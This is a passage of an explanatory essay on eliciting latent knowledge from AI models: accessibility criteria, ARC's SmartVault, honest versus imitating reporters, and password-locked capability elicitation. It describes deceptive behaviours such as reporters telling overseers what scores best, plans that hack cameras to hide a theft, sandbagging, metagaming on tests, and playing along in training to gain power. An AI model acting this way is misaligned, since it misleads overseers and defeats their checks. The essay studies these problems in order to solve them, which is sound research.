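# When is an AI's knowledge accessible? Training a model to report what it knows from labels people can produce

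## What is the criterion, and why would anyone need it?

Developers can usually measure how well an AI system does its job, but finding out what it has learned about the world is much harder. *Inaccessible Information* (Christiano, 2020) gives the example of a model (a program whose behaviour comes from training on data) that predicts what a person called Alice will say next. Its developers can check each prediction against what Alice then says. The model may also have learned a lot about what Alice is thinking, because that would help it predict her speech. But it outputs only predictions of speech, and nobody can check what it has learned about her thoughts against the thoughts themselves. To find out what it has learned about them, developers can ask it what Alice would say in various situations and guess from the answers.

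The people overseeing a model could also try training it to answer questions about what it has learned. Under one proposed criterion, a model's knowledge is accessible to them if they could train it to report that knowledge correctly using only example answers they can supply. They can't supply answers to most of the interesting questions, so whether the knowledge is accessible depends on how the trained model answers questions the examples don't cover.

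### Why checkable answers are not enough

Alice is one of about ten cases in which Christiano sets a question that people can check beside a nearby one that they mostly cannot. Some of the others, lightly reworded:

| What people can check | What they would like to know |
|---|---|
| What does my financial statement show? | How much money do I really have? |
| What do I see on my computer screen? | Has someone compromised the computer? |
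| How will senators vote? | What alliances and agreements exist in the senate? |
| Will the machine break tomorrow? | Does a component have damage that is hard to observe? |
| Is this argument convincing? | Is it correct? |

The two columns usually agree, so people can manage with the left one alone. They differ when something interferes with the evidence. A bank statement lists figures, but the account holder cares about who effectively controls the account and what would happen if they tried to spend the money.

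Suppose people use AI to choose plans, and judge the plans only by results they can check. Christiano compares this to a company that makes every decision by A/B test, trying two versions of something and keeping whichever scores better on an easily measured number. He expects such a company to use up every resource it doesn't measure. Its code would become impossible to maintain, its customers would lose their goodwill towards it, and it would fall out with its regulators. Similarly, a plan can show good results throughout while doing harm that the people approving it don't see, such as leaking critical information or alienating an important ally. Other parties may also hide the harm on purpose.

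Christiano argues that competition makes it hard to simply avoid AI systems that act on things people can't check. If uncheckable facts matter as much to running a business as he suspects, systems that use them will outcompete systems that don't. He also sees an asymmetry, because people who want to steer by human flourishing need access to one particular, difficult quantity, while a dangerous system needs only some long-term goal that training happens to make available and that influence would serve. An example is total reward over the next fifty years, learned as an extension of total reward over the next fifty minutes. He calls the argument informal and leaves the size of the problem open. It also assumes that people care about what is really happening and would not settle for appearances. Someone who cared only about their own life expectancy, and could get reliable predictions of it,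 would not need access to the AI's other knowledge.

Another response is to check more things. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes an AI system that guards a diamond. The diamond's owners could surround it with many independent sensors, which ARC thinks is sensible but not satisfactory. Sensors may stop working as a safeguard once the system can carry out sufficiently complex plans, and ARC considers it unstable to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it. ARC would rather have access to what the system itself knows about the situation. The general problem is now named after the report. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means training a model to report what it knows about things its overseers cannot observe.

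Asking the model to justify its conclusions helps less than one might expect. Christiano isn't very worried about scientific theories, because they are usually very simple, but he worries more about intuitions. A person who senses that Alice dislikes them, or that a piece of code will be hard to maintain, often can't justify the hunch except by saying that similar ones have been right before. Most of a model's knowledge may be like this.

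### What training settles, and what it leaves open

*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* (Flint, 2020) points out that machine learning is an odd way to build things. Engineers define a huge space of candidate programs and a procedure for scoring them, then search for a program that scores well. In a neural network, the candidates differ only in their weights, the millions or trillions of numbers that determine how the network turns an input into an output. When the training data are questions paired with answers, the answers are called labels. The loss measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels, and training repeatedly adjusts the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss.

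A model's generalization is how it behaves on inputs that were not in the training data, and the labels don't determine it. Suppose a model has learned from three examples: 1 goes to 2, 2 goes to 4, and 3 goes to 6. Doubling and the rule "double anything up to 3, and answer 0 for anything larger" both fit these examples with a loss of zero, but they give different answers for 4. Most training methods would choose doubling. A method's inductive bias is whatever makes it choose one function over another when both fit the data equally well. It may be a preference for simple functions, or for ones that take little computation, or a by-product of the search that nobody designed.

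The predictor is the model whose knowledge the overseers want, for instance the one that predicts Alice's speech. The reporter answers the overseers' questions using the predictor's internal computation. It can be an extra output of the same network or a second network attached to it.

Flint gives an example that combines these ideas. In it, people invent machine learning before Newton's mechanics. Astronomers record the positions of the planets over a few hundred days, train a predictor on the records, and get accurate forecasts many days ahead. They also want to know why the planets move as they do, but they can't read that off the weights. So they attach a reporter and train it to describe in plain language what is going on. But nobody knows the law of gravity, so nobody can label the reporter's descriptions right or wrong. The astronomers could reward short, plausible descriptions, but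 the reporter would then learn to produce those whether or not they were true.

A commenter under Flint's reply objected to the set-up because ancient astronomers predicted the sky without knowing Newton's law of gravity, so an accurate predictor need not contain it. That seems right, and it matters for the criterion. Good predictions are evidence that a model knows something, but we can't tell from them what it knows, and no reporter can extract knowledge that the predictor lacks.

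### Reporting a belief and reporting the truth

"Knows" and "believes" are shorthand here and don't imply consciousness or sincerity. A predictor believes that a component is sound if its internal computation represents the component as sound and uses that representation to make predictions.

Suppose the component has a hairline crack that doesn't show up in the predictor's data. An honest reporter, meaning one that says what the predictor believes, will answer that the component is sound, even though this is false. A reporter that answered "cracked" would misreport what the predictor believes. The criterion requires only honesty, which is a weaker demand than truth because the reporter doesn't have to know more than the predictor does. Honesty is also harder to test, because labels come from what people know about the world, and nobody has a list of the predictor's beliefs to check the answers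 against.

In the criterion, the overseers are the people who do the training, with whatever tools they have. The example answers must be producible labels, meaning that the overseers can supply them at acceptable cost and have good reason to think them correct. A label that only an all-knowing annotator could write doesn't count. The reporter must also be right on questions that no label covered, which is called transfer. Without transfer the criterion would be pointless, because the overseers would learn only what they had already written down. The formal statement specifies how often the reporter must be right, and over which questions.

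One assumption is that the predictor's belief can be put into words people understand. *Introduction to inaccessible information*, an explainer for newcomers, describes a hypothetical model that attributes Alice's cough to exotic nanobots, for which the people asking have no concept. The reporter might then give the answer a person would give on seeing her cough, that Alice is sick. A better reporter would add that it cannot put the cause into human terms, and that the cause will mislead ordinary diagnosis. One commenter on the explainer found all such examples slightly suspect, since anyone who can name the missing information has already fitted it into human concepts. Beliefs that can't be put into human terms are a smaller worry for the questions in the table, because people understand what it means for a computer to be compromised even when they can't tell whether theirs is.

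### Where the criterion comes from

Christiano's 2020 definition gave two ways for information to become accessible, and neither mentioned labels. One was direct checking, in which people test a claim themselves with the help of other accessible information. A claim counts as checkable if people can test it even once during training. Experiments widen this category somewhat, since a randomized trial can check what Alice would do, but only under conditions the experimenter can create.

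The other route was transfer, in which the simplest model that provides some checkable information also provides other information. Christiano counted that other information as accessible too. A model trained to predict the next minute, hour and day might also predict the next year. If the simplest way to predict tomorrow correctly were a full physical simulation, for example, one could run the simulation for longer. He called such transfer "kind of dicey" and did not claim to know whether long-range forecasts were accessible. He called information inaccessible if people could not reach it by either route or by any chain of the two.

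Alice's thoughts meet neither condition. People can't check them, and predicting her speech doesn't lead a model to start describing her mind in English. The model may already compute nearly everything such a description needs and still lack what Christiano called the "last mile", the machinery that turns an internal representation into an answer. That June, the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of research on making AI systems do what people intend, summarized the problem: people know how to train models only on accessible information, but they want models that use inaccessible information.

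Later discussion of the essay moved training into the definition itself. Information inside a model is accessible, under this definition, when there is a straightforward way to set up training so that the model reliably and accurately communicates it. This is close to the criterion above, which adds that the training must use labels people can produce. The 2020 definition depends on the simplest model that fits, whereas an actual training method has its own inductive bias and may settle on a different model. Under the newer definition, overseers can also try to make information accessible by training a reporter on the questions about Alice they can answer and seeing whether it generalizes to the others. Christiano had left room for this in 2020, when he told readers not to conclude yet that the information he called inaccessible was really out of reach.

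### The naive training strategy

Christiano (2021) sets out the most direct approach in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. He wrote down a plain version so that he could study how it fails, and he did not present it as new or as a method he trusted.

A developer trains an AI system to do some task, such as making money, and at the same time to answer a wide range of questions about what is happening in the world, such as why Alice has just wired $1,000 to the developer's account. To teach it to answer questions, the developer picks ones that people can answer reliably and uses their answers as labels in ordinary supervised training. The developer later asks the system the remaining questions, which have no labels, and hopes the answers are correct.

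Christiano wants the system to provide information about the world, which he separates from an explanation of why it made a given decision. If it bought a stock because it predicts a merger announcement, it should report that prediction. If it predicts the announcement because it inferred that executives of the two companies have been in talks for the past month, it should report the talks. The system should answer questions well, using whatever knowledge it uses to do the task well.

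There may be a fairly simple way to translate the system's model of the world into ordinary language, and a reporter that used it would do well on every reliable label. The hope is that training has an inductive bias towards this translation, in which case the reporter might keep applying it to questions that nobody could have labelled. But a reporter that predicted what a person would answer would do equally well on the same labels, and it would go wrong on questions that people don't know enough to answer.

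After seven years of conversations with machine learning researchers, Christiano had the impression that many optimists about alignment expected a strategy like this to get sufficiently capable models to report their beliefs honestly, if developers found the right approach. Many alignment researchers, however, were very sceptical of the entire project. Christiano had mostly avoided the naive strategy in his own work because he feared it would produce the wrong kind of reporter, but he thought the sceptics were giving up too early. He wanted to find the simplest case in which the problem is hard before calling it hard.

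## What exactly has to be true for knowledge to count as accessible?

To state the criterion precisely, let Q be the set of questions the overseers want answered. Each x in Q is a question about one situation, such as whether a particular machine part has a crack. Let b(x) be the predictor's belief about x, and let h(x) be the answer the labeler would give if asked, with or without good grounds. P is the part of Q where h(x) is a producible label. The training method A takes the predictor and the labels on P and returns a reporter r that answers every question in Q.

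The predictor's knowledge about Q is accessible, given P and A, if r(x) = b(x) for every x in Q.

This assumes the labels agree with the predictor's beliefs on P. When the predictor is mistaken, a correct label trains the reporter to misstate what the predictor believes.

The "every x" requirement is also too strict for any real system, so in practice the overseers would allow some rate of error. They have to measure that rate outside P, especially where b(x) and h(x) differ. Suppose Q has 1,000 questions, 990 of them have producible labels, and the labeler would be fooled on the other ten. A reporter that always answers h(x) would score 99% on Q but get the ten questions the overseers needed help with wrong.

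Nobody has a formal definition of b(x). ARC's informal signs that a model knows something include an internal representation that helps the model predict, and a question about something definite in the world whose effects people roughly understand. ARC also limits itself to questions that already mean something to people. In one example, an AI represents the world as constantly changing physical fields and has no concept of a chair. It should still answer yes when asked whether this is the chair someone sat on a minute ago. But if somebody has since swapped the chair for a lookalike, "it's the same chair, nothing happened to it" is plainly the wrong answer.

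### A relation between four things

Suppose a predictor uses the sound of machines to forecast when they will break. It represents cracks because they change the sound and shorten a machine's life. The overseers can see cracks on the surface of a part but not inside it.

| Part | Predictor's belief b(x) | Labeler's answer h(x) | Producible label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, from a batch that passed an X-ray | Sound | Sound | Yes |
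| Cracked on the surface | Cracked | Cracked | Yes |
| Cracked inside | Cracked | Sound | No |

A reporter that reads the predictor's representation of cracks fits all the labels people can produce, and so does one that works out what a person would see on the surface. The two differ only on the bottom row, so whether the predictor's knowledge of inner cracks is accessible depends on which one the training method returns.

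Changing any one of four things can change the verdict:

- **The fact.** If the overseers ask only about surface cracks, either reporter will do.
- **The model.** A predictor that works from photographs may have no belief about inner cracks, and then there is nothing to report.
- **The labels.** If the overseers saw open some parts and label the inner cracks they find, the reporter that predicts what shows on the surface no longer fits (though other bad reporters may).
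- **The training method.** One that prefers short programs may pick a different reporter from one that prefers fast programs.

So whether a fact is inaccessible depends on the model and on the labels and training methods people have at the time.

### What "could train it" means

The criterion says that overseers *could* train the model to report what it knows, and this can mean at least three things.

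Calling knowledge accessible might mean only that some training run would produce an honest reporter, which is almost always true. If a network of the reporter's size can compute b(x) from the predictor's internal computation, then some setting of the reporter's weights does so. If training begins at that setting, the reporter already answers every labelled question correctly, so there is no error to correct and training doesn't change it. A successful run therefore exists for any belief the reporter can express, even if the overseers have only one label. By the same argument, another run ends with an imitating reporter. Nobody could pick the good starting point without already knowing how to read the predictor's beliefs.

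It is more useful to call knowledge accessible when a procedure chosen in advance works. The overseers commit to A and P before anyone sees how the reporter does elsewhere. If they try fifty methods and keep the one that does best on held-back answers, those answers have helped to choose the reporter and belong in P. One success could still be luck, so it is more convincing if the same procedure works on many different predictors. ARC has a stricter standard. It wants a procedure that works however the predictor reasons, and it counts a single plausible counterexample as a failure.

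The strongest meaning also requires that the overseers can tell the procedure worked. An honest reporter is of limited use to them if they have no more reason to trust it than to trust an imitating one. How they could get evidence that the procedure worked is a separate problem with its own literature. It seems clearest to call knowledge accessible when a procedure chosen in advance works, even if no one can tell that it did.

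### Christiano's definition as a closure

In Christiano's 2020 definition, the accessible facts are the smallest set closed under both checking and transfer. "Closed" means that applying either operation to facts in the set only gives facts already in the set. One way to build the set is to start with what people can check unaided, then repeatedly add whatever the facts so far let them check and whatever the simplest model of those facts also gets right, until there is nothing new to add. Without the word "smallest", everything would count as accessible, because the set of all facts is also closed.

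For example, suppose a company wants to know who logged in to one of its computers last night. The computer keeps a log, but an intruder could have altered the program that displays it, so at first the staff can check only what the program shows, not who logged in. They then attach the disk to a machine they trust and find that the system files match the manufacturer's copies. Now they can also check who logged in, because they can rely on the displayed log (assuming nobody tampered with the log itself). If they do this for a hundred computers, they can train a model on the results. Suppose the simplest model that gets those hundred right is also right about the thousand computers nobody has opened. The login histories of those thousand then become accessible by transfer, and the staff can use them to check whether one stolen account was used across the whole company.

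In the notation above, checking enlarges P, and the training method provides transfer. The closure definition amounts to applying the criterion repeatedly, using each round's answers to make labels for the next.

Errors can build up along such a chain. If each of five steps is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the whole chain is right about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Christiano acknowledged that checkability comes in degrees, but his definition treats it as all or nothing.

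People also need a way to tell whether transfer worked. A reader of the essay objected that the simplest model might give false answers to the questions nobody can check. Christiano replied that a fact counts as accessible only if the model transfers to reporting it *correctly*. A model that gives Neptune's weight as 100 kilograms has not made that weight accessible. The reader answered that this doesn't help much unless people can tell correct transfer from incorrect transfer. I think the objection is right, and it matters more for a chain than for a single step, because people who use one round's answers to label the next are already relying on those answers.

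### Eliciting knowledge or teaching it

A reporter can also give right answers because training taught it something the predictor never knew. With enough labelled cracks, a large reporter might learn to detect cracks directly from the raw sound. The overseers would have a useful crack detector but would have learned nothing about the predictor's beliefs.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction for prompts, the text that people give a language model. It counts a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and a prompt isn't reasonable if it supplies the ability. Asking a model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but giving it a French-English dictionary is not. Labels can also supply the knowledge they are meant to bring out.

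One test is to train a second model, which lacks the knowledge, on the same labels with the same method. If the second model answers just as well, the labels were enough to teach the answers. If only the original does well, it was probably drawing on something it already had. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) sets up this comparison for unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget something. Further training on harmless data that leaves out the forgotten material tends to bring that material back. Ideally, the same training should not produce the material in a model retrained without it.

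The second model must never have had the knowledge, because unlearning often only hides it. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) tested several unlearning methods on facts that models had learned in their original training. For every method that largely preserved the model's other abilities, an attack recovered at least 88% of the model's accuracy from before unlearning. Retraining a large model from scratch without the relevant data is a cleaner control, but it costs far more than unlearning.

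Greenblatt and colleagues got around this by deliberately hiding abilities. They trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password by fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller set of examples. On tasks with long written answers, such as programming, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of it. A multiple-choice exam covering many subjects needed a few hundred demonstrations. Training on 512 demonstrations from one area usually helped in the other areas about as much as training on 512 drawn from all of them.

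That last result is encouraging for transfer, but the demonstrations were better than anything the weak behaviour would produce, so training on them pushed the model away from that behaviour. Labels on P don't necessarily push a reporter away from imitation, because an imitating reporter already fits them. Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that abilities hidden in other ways may be less prominent in the model and harder to bring out. In a small test, models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that acquired it later.

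Another clue is how much a model has to absorb from its training. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half the gap between an original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. A hundred parameters at 16 bits each hold only 200 bytes, which is very little room for a new skill, so most of the skill was presumably there already.

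Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn this idea into a measure. Just before the model trains on each label, they record how surprising it finds that label, in bits. They subtract the finished model's average surprise on new examples, and add up the differences:

excess description length = sum over all training labels of (surprise before training on the label − final average surprise on new examples)

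Suppose the finished model averages 0.1 bits per label. For a model that already has the skill, the first label might be worth 1 bit, the second 0.2, and the rest 0.1 each. Subtracting 0.1 from each label gives a total of 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 bit. A model that has to learn the skill might average 0.6 bits over a thousand labels, for a total of 500 bits. If the labels are random, the expected total is zero, because nothing in them helps with new examples. *Bits That Count* applied this measure to real language models and found that eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. Its controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

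Like accessibility, the measure depends on the training method. It also can't show that a reporter is honest. A predictor that already has a good model of people may need only a few bits of training to start giving the answers a person would give. That would also count as eliciting, but it would elicit the predictor's knowledge of the labeler rather than its belief about the crack.

### When the labels cover the question

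The problem is much easier when overseers can check what they are asking for. Joe Carlsmith hypothesizes that, with rare exceptions, existing training methods can get a model to do a task if the model is capable of it but not wildly superhuman, and people can check whether it has done it. He calls this "no sandbagging on checkable tasks". Sandbagging usually means deliberately doing worse than one can, but he also includes cases where a model doesn't know what it can do.

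In his example, people have a computer they don't know how to hack, and only someone who had hacked it could make a blue banana appear on the screen. They want to know whether a model can hack it. The model can, but would hate to. According to the hypothesis, they can probably train the model to produce the banana anyway.

The main argument in favour is that the model already has the ability, and the check gives training something to reward. Carlsmith quotes Carl Shulman, who contrasts such a model with a communist spy in the Manhattan Project. The spy could do good work while staying loyal to another cause because nobody was adjusting his brain each time he helped or hindered the project, whereas training does adjust the model in this way.

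The main argument against this hypothesis is that training can only reward successes that occur. If every attempt fails and people don't know what a successful one looks like, they have nothing to reinforce. This is why Carlsmith also states a weaker hypothesis, limited to tasks people can already do and so can demonstrate. A model trying to hide an ability might still avoid failing on purpose, since it may be unable to tell which tasks people can demonstrate. But that would depend on the model's uncertainty, not on the training signal alone. Carlsmith was unsure whether either argument succeeds.

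The password experiments bear on both. When Greenblatt and colleagues had no good demonstrations and could only mark answers right or wrong, training still recovered most of the hidden performance in programming, as long as the weak behaviour sometimes succeeded. In mathematics, the models had learned to imitate a model so weak that training rarely found a correct solution to reward, and the results were worse. These models weren't trying to resist, so the experiments are better evidence about how hard it is to find a first success than about deliberate sandbagging.

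If the hypothesis is true, overseers could use models to help them check harder tasks, then use models trained on those tasks to check even harder ones. Christiano's accessible set grows in a similar way. Even then, we wouldn't know what happens outside P. Carlsmith gives the example of research ideas for making AI safe. If people can't check which ideas will work, they can only train a model to produce ideas that look good to them.

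### Whether to look for another approach

*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* draws a more radical conclusion from the 2020 essay, reading it as a strong general argument against building AI by searching for whatever scores well on a test. Flint compares this search to a chopstick factory where one department makes sticks of every shape and another returns only scores. People instead design most of the things they make, from toothbrushes to aeroplanes. He argues that people need to look inside a model and understand how it works to know whether it is honest.

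Christiano answered that search is beating design badly in AI, and that "design" is nearly another word for finding some way to do it. He was more hopeful about design if AI systems did the designing, but thought it wise to prepare for a world that relies on search. The best reply seems to come from another commenter, who said that even if people understand every part of a system when they switch it on, it will change once it reads a book, and what it has learned may be as opaque as the weights of any other network. That commenter mostly worked on systems with hand-written learning rules, and found that inaccessible information was still a problem there.

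Flint agreed that a well-designed system would probably still use search to make sense of its data. His proposal is also compatible with the criterion, because the formal statement doesn't restrict A to looking at answers. A may inspect the predictor's internal computation, as long as it returns a reporter that is right about all of Q.

A later reviewer of the Christiano essay that included training in the definition was pessimistic about every method of this kind. The reviewer thought that safety and performance probably trade off unavoidably, so that any way of unlocking inaccessible information would either open a new line of attack or make the system perform worse. The reviewer preferred to aim for a period in which safe superhuman systems are in use and dangerous ones are not, and to use that time to build defences.

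ARC's problem statement addresses the worry about performance by requiring that a solution use a similar amount of computation in training, run in similar time, and do the original task about as well. There is some reason to hope that honest reporting would require little extra computation or loss of performance, since the predictor has already worked out what is going on and the reporter only has to translate it. But ARC accepts that the translation could be more complicated than the predictor itself, in which case the extra computation or loss of performance might be large. The reviewer gave no proof that a trade-off is unavoidable, and ARC had no method that avoids one. In 2021 Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that the problem can be solved even in the worst case.

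## Why can a reporter that imitates the labeler fit the same labels as an honest one?

ARC looks for the worst case by inventing simple situations where it is easy to see what a model could do. The main example in its 2021 report is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond from theft using many sensors and actuators (devices that act on the room, such as locks). The owners can watch the room through a camera, but they don't know how to operate the actuators well enough to stop a clever robber, so they train an AI system to do it.

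The system is built around a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a sequence of actions the vault might take, and predicts the video the camera would record next. People rate some of these predicted videos, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. The vault then searches through many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video should get the best rating.

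Many of these plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge them only by the video. Such a plan might end with a fake diamond on the pedestal, or with a camera that keeps showing a diamond after the real one is gone. Either way the video looks fine, so the search may well choose the plan.

The predictor, however, probably represents what happened. A tampered camera no longer shows the room, so the predictor has to account for the tampering to forecast the camera's picture correctly. The owners therefore add a reporter and ask it whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. If it answers no, they can reject the plan without understanding how the theft works.

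Training the reporter requires clips that people can label reliably. ARC suggests letting a much weaker AI run the vault, so that people can work out everything that happens from the video and the list of actions. The weak AI may sometimes tamper with the camera, but only in ways that are obvious to the people watching. From here on, we assume that every label is correct. Mistakes would make the problem worse, because an imitating reporter could fit the wrong labels better than an honest one.

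### How the predictor and the labeler reason

To work out what the reporter might learn, ARC assumes that the predictor works internally as a Bayes net, which is a set of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first. For example, "a robber gets in" might point to "the diamond moves", which might point to "what the camera shows". For each variable, the net gives the probability of every value, given the values of the variables that point to it. Together these probabilities determine the probability of every combination of values for all the variables.

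You can easily generate a random story from a Bayes net by starting at the top and picking a value for each variable in turn. Inference, which means working back from an observation to its likely causes, can be extremely hard. In principle, you could list every possible story, cross out those that contradict the observation, and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to one. A real system would have to approximate this.

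The predictor first fixes the variables it has been given, which are the first part of the video and the planned actions. It then computes the probabilities of all its other variables, which could be anything from the voltage on a wire to whether the diamond is in the room. The probabilities for the second part of the video are its forecast. If it predicts that the camera will show a diamond *because* a robber will tamper with the camera, the probabilities it computed must represent the tampering somewhere.

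In this test case the labeler also has a Bayes net, but its variables are the ones people use, such as robbers and diamonds. The labeler sees both parts of the video and the list of actions, infers the likely values of these variables, and uses the relevant ones to answer the question.

Suppose the labeler thinks that one clip in 100 involves a theft, and that one theft in 1,000 fools the camera. A clip shows the diamond in place throughout. Either there was no theft, which has a probability of 0.99, or there was a theft that fooled the camera, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001. The labeler therefore puts the chance that the diamond is gone at 0.00001 / 0.99001, or about 1 in 100,000, and answers that it is still there.

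The predictor can follow the actions that the labeler couldn't. Suppose that in its net, those actions lead with 97% probability to someone carrying the diamond away while a recording plays over the camera's feed. The predictor then forecasts the video that the labeler saw, and it also assigns a 97% probability to the diamond being gone.

### The two reporters

The honest reporter, which ARC calls the direct translator, converts the predictor's variables into the labeler's. For example, the labeler may have one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor may have a variable for every point in space that records what is there. The reporter finds the points that contain the diamond and checks which of the labeler's values fits them. It then answers from the variables the labeler would have used.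 In the case above, it finds a 97% chance that the diamond is gone and reports that.

The imitating reporter, which ARC calls the human simulator, uses much less of the predictor's computation. It takes the first part of the video, the actions, and the predicted second part, and infers what a person would conclude from them. So it reaches the labeler's figure of 1 in 100,000 and answers that the diamond is safe, even though the predictor has already calculated that the diamond is probably gone.

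Christiano wrote both reporters as formulas in *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* (2021). Slightly simplified, for a question q and a video v, they are:

honest answer = Answer(q, c(what the predictor infers from v))

imitating answer = Answer(q, what the labeler would infer from v)

"Answer" turns beliefs expressed in the labeler's terms into a reply, and c translates the predictor's terms into the labeler's. Suppose a video shows a cat in a room. In one situation, REAL, the cat is there. In another, FAKE, someone has hacked the camera to show a cat. The predictor represents each situation in its own terms, and c maps its REAL to the labeler's REAL and its FAKE to the labeler's FAKE. The imitating reporter can work out the labeler's beliefs only from the video, which is the same in both situations, so it maps both to REAL. Christiano doesn't think human minds really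 work like this, but he expects the same difficulty in more realistic settings.

The translation also has to leave out anything the labeler has no concept for, like the nanobots behind Alice's cough. Christiano at first expected this to be a severe problem but later came to think it probably isn't. He reasoned that events people can't understand would likely do harm only through consequences they can understand, which an honest reporter could still describe.

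*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, a forum post, argues that a "human simulator" need not be trying to please people, though the name can suggest it. The reporter can reason for itself from the video, much as a person would. It then can't answer hard questions because it doesn't use what the predictor has worked out. On this view, the two reporters differ in structure, in which parts of the predictor they read, but not necessarily in motive. The post also points out that a reporter might reason for itself in a way that isn't quite human and still get every training question right. The human simulator is only the easiest of these reporters to describe. Researchers still use ARC's names for the two reporters, for instance in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which proposes training a model under several strengths of oversight.

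### Why the labels can't separate them

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) compares two worlds in which the camera shows the same thing. In one, the diamond is safe. In the other, someone has hacked the camera and stolen the diamond. When asked whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, the direct translator answers yes for the first world and no for the second. The human simulator has to give the same answer for both worlds, and it answers yes.

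The training clips don't include worlds like the second. The following example uses invented numbers and assumes that the predictor is right about every clip. People can see an open theft on the video but not a concealed one.

| Clips | Number | Honest reporter correct | Imitating reporter correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, no theft | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Training, open theft | 100 | 100 | 100 |
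| **Training, total** | **1,000** | **1,000** | **1,000** |
| Later, no theft | 850 | 850 | 850 |
| Later, open theft | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Later, concealed theft | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| **Later, total** | **1,000** | **1,000** | **950** |

Both reporters get a perfect score in training because the owners label only clips that people understand, and on those clips the predictor's belief b(x) and the labeler's answer h(x) are the same. Choosing clips this way makes the labels reliable, but it also ensures that training never penalizes a reporter for imitating the labeler.

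Training on another million clips of open thefts wouldn't help, because neither reporter makes errors on them that training could correct. Which reporter results depends on the inductive bias of training, including whether training favours simple functions and, if so, which reporter is simpler.

Many other functions fit the labels. One could answer every question correctly until 2022 and say "banana" from then on. ARC ignores functions like this because it expects ordinary ways of discouraging needless complexity to rule them out. The imitating reporter is a more serious candidate because it contains no arbitrary exception. A person produced the labels by watching a video and drawing conclusions, and the reporter computes what such a person would conclude. ARC notes that, in that sense, the reporter correctly describes how the labels were produced.

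Training sometimes settles on the wrong one of two rules that fit equally well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in which an agent learned to play a video game where it earned its reward by collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so nothing in training distinguished seeking the coin from running to the right, and the agent learned to run to the right. This case doesn't show how often a reporter would go wrong, because running right is easier to learn than looking for a coin, while it isn't obvious which of the two reporters is easier to learn.

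A score of 950 out of 1,000 may also make the imitating reporter look safer than it is. Suppose the later clips are forecasts for 1,000 plans that the vault is considering. The imitating reporter says the diamond is safe in 900 of them, but it is gone in 50 of those. The vault searches for the plan with the best-looking result, so it may lose the diamond more often than the roughly 6% of the time it would by picking at random among the 900. A recording of an undisturbed diamond may look better than live video of a robber who almost reaches it, and the harder the vault searches, the more concealed thefts it may find. With an honest reporter, the owners could reject all 50 of those plans.

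### Giving whatever answer scores best

The owners might try to get rid of the imitating reporter by changing what they reward. Instead of rewarding answers that match the labeler's, they could show experts two answers, reward the one the experts prefer, and penalize answers that contradict each other. A reporter that predicts what one labeler would say might then score badly.

Christiano had already described a wider class of bad reporters in 2020, which he called the instrumental policy. A reporter of this kind gives whichever answer it expects to score best. Suppose the predictor models Alice's behaviour and someone asks whether she is actually happy. An honest reporter puts the predictor's model of her psychology into words. The instrumental policy gives the answer it predicts the person asking would find most believable.

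We can see why a new scoring rule doesn't remove it by writing L(x, y) for the loss that a reporter receives when it answers y to question x. The instrumental policy gives the answer y* that makes this loss as small as possible. So for any other reporter r,

L(x, y*) ≤ L(x, r(x))

This holds for every choice of L, even when r is the honest reporter. At best, the owners can design L so that the honest answer always has the lowest possible loss, and then the honest reporter and the instrumental policy tie. If the truth sometimes looks slightly wrong to the people doing the scoring, the instrumental policy gets a lower loss than the honest reporter. When the rule is simply to match the labeler, the instrumental policy gives the same answers as the human simulator. Under the experts' rule, the human simulator may be penalized, while the instrumental policy predicts the experts' preferences and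 keeps its answers consistent.

The instrumental policy gives the true answer whenever that answer scores best. According to *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, the policy fails when people can't tell a good answerer from a bad one. A better scoring rule can help by making those cases rarer, but the policy will still fail in the ones that remain.

The inequality assumes that the model can predict L. A weak model may understand its own training so poorly that honest answers score better than its attempts to answer strategically. Christiano thought this advantage would probably disappear by the time models reached human level. He also acknowledged that consistency checks and questions with very many possible answers complicate the argument, but he thought the basic idea was solid.

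There is now some evidence that models reason about how people will score them. In March 2026 OpenAI described what it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about whether it is in a test and what the test rewards. OpenAI found elaborate reasoning of this kind in some scenarios by the end of one kind of training meant to improve capabilities. This reasoning was sometimes wrong. For example, a model might recognize a test of whether it would refuse dangerous instructions, but conclude that the test rewarded following them. These findings make it less far-fetched that a model would try to work out which answers score best, although they don't show that a reporter trained on factual questions about a diamond would do so.

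*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, an essay on where AI systems' motivations come from, makes a similar point about behaviour in general. A model that aims for reward, a model that plays along in training to gain power later, and a model with a mix of habits that happened to score well can all behave identically in training and very differently afterwards. The instrumental policy doesn't have to involve a plan to gain power. Christiano often had in mind a model that aims for a low loss as an end in itself.

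### What counts as a clear failure

An honest reporter can make mistakes too, since the predictor may be wrong. ARC says that a training method has failed only if some answer meets three conditions.

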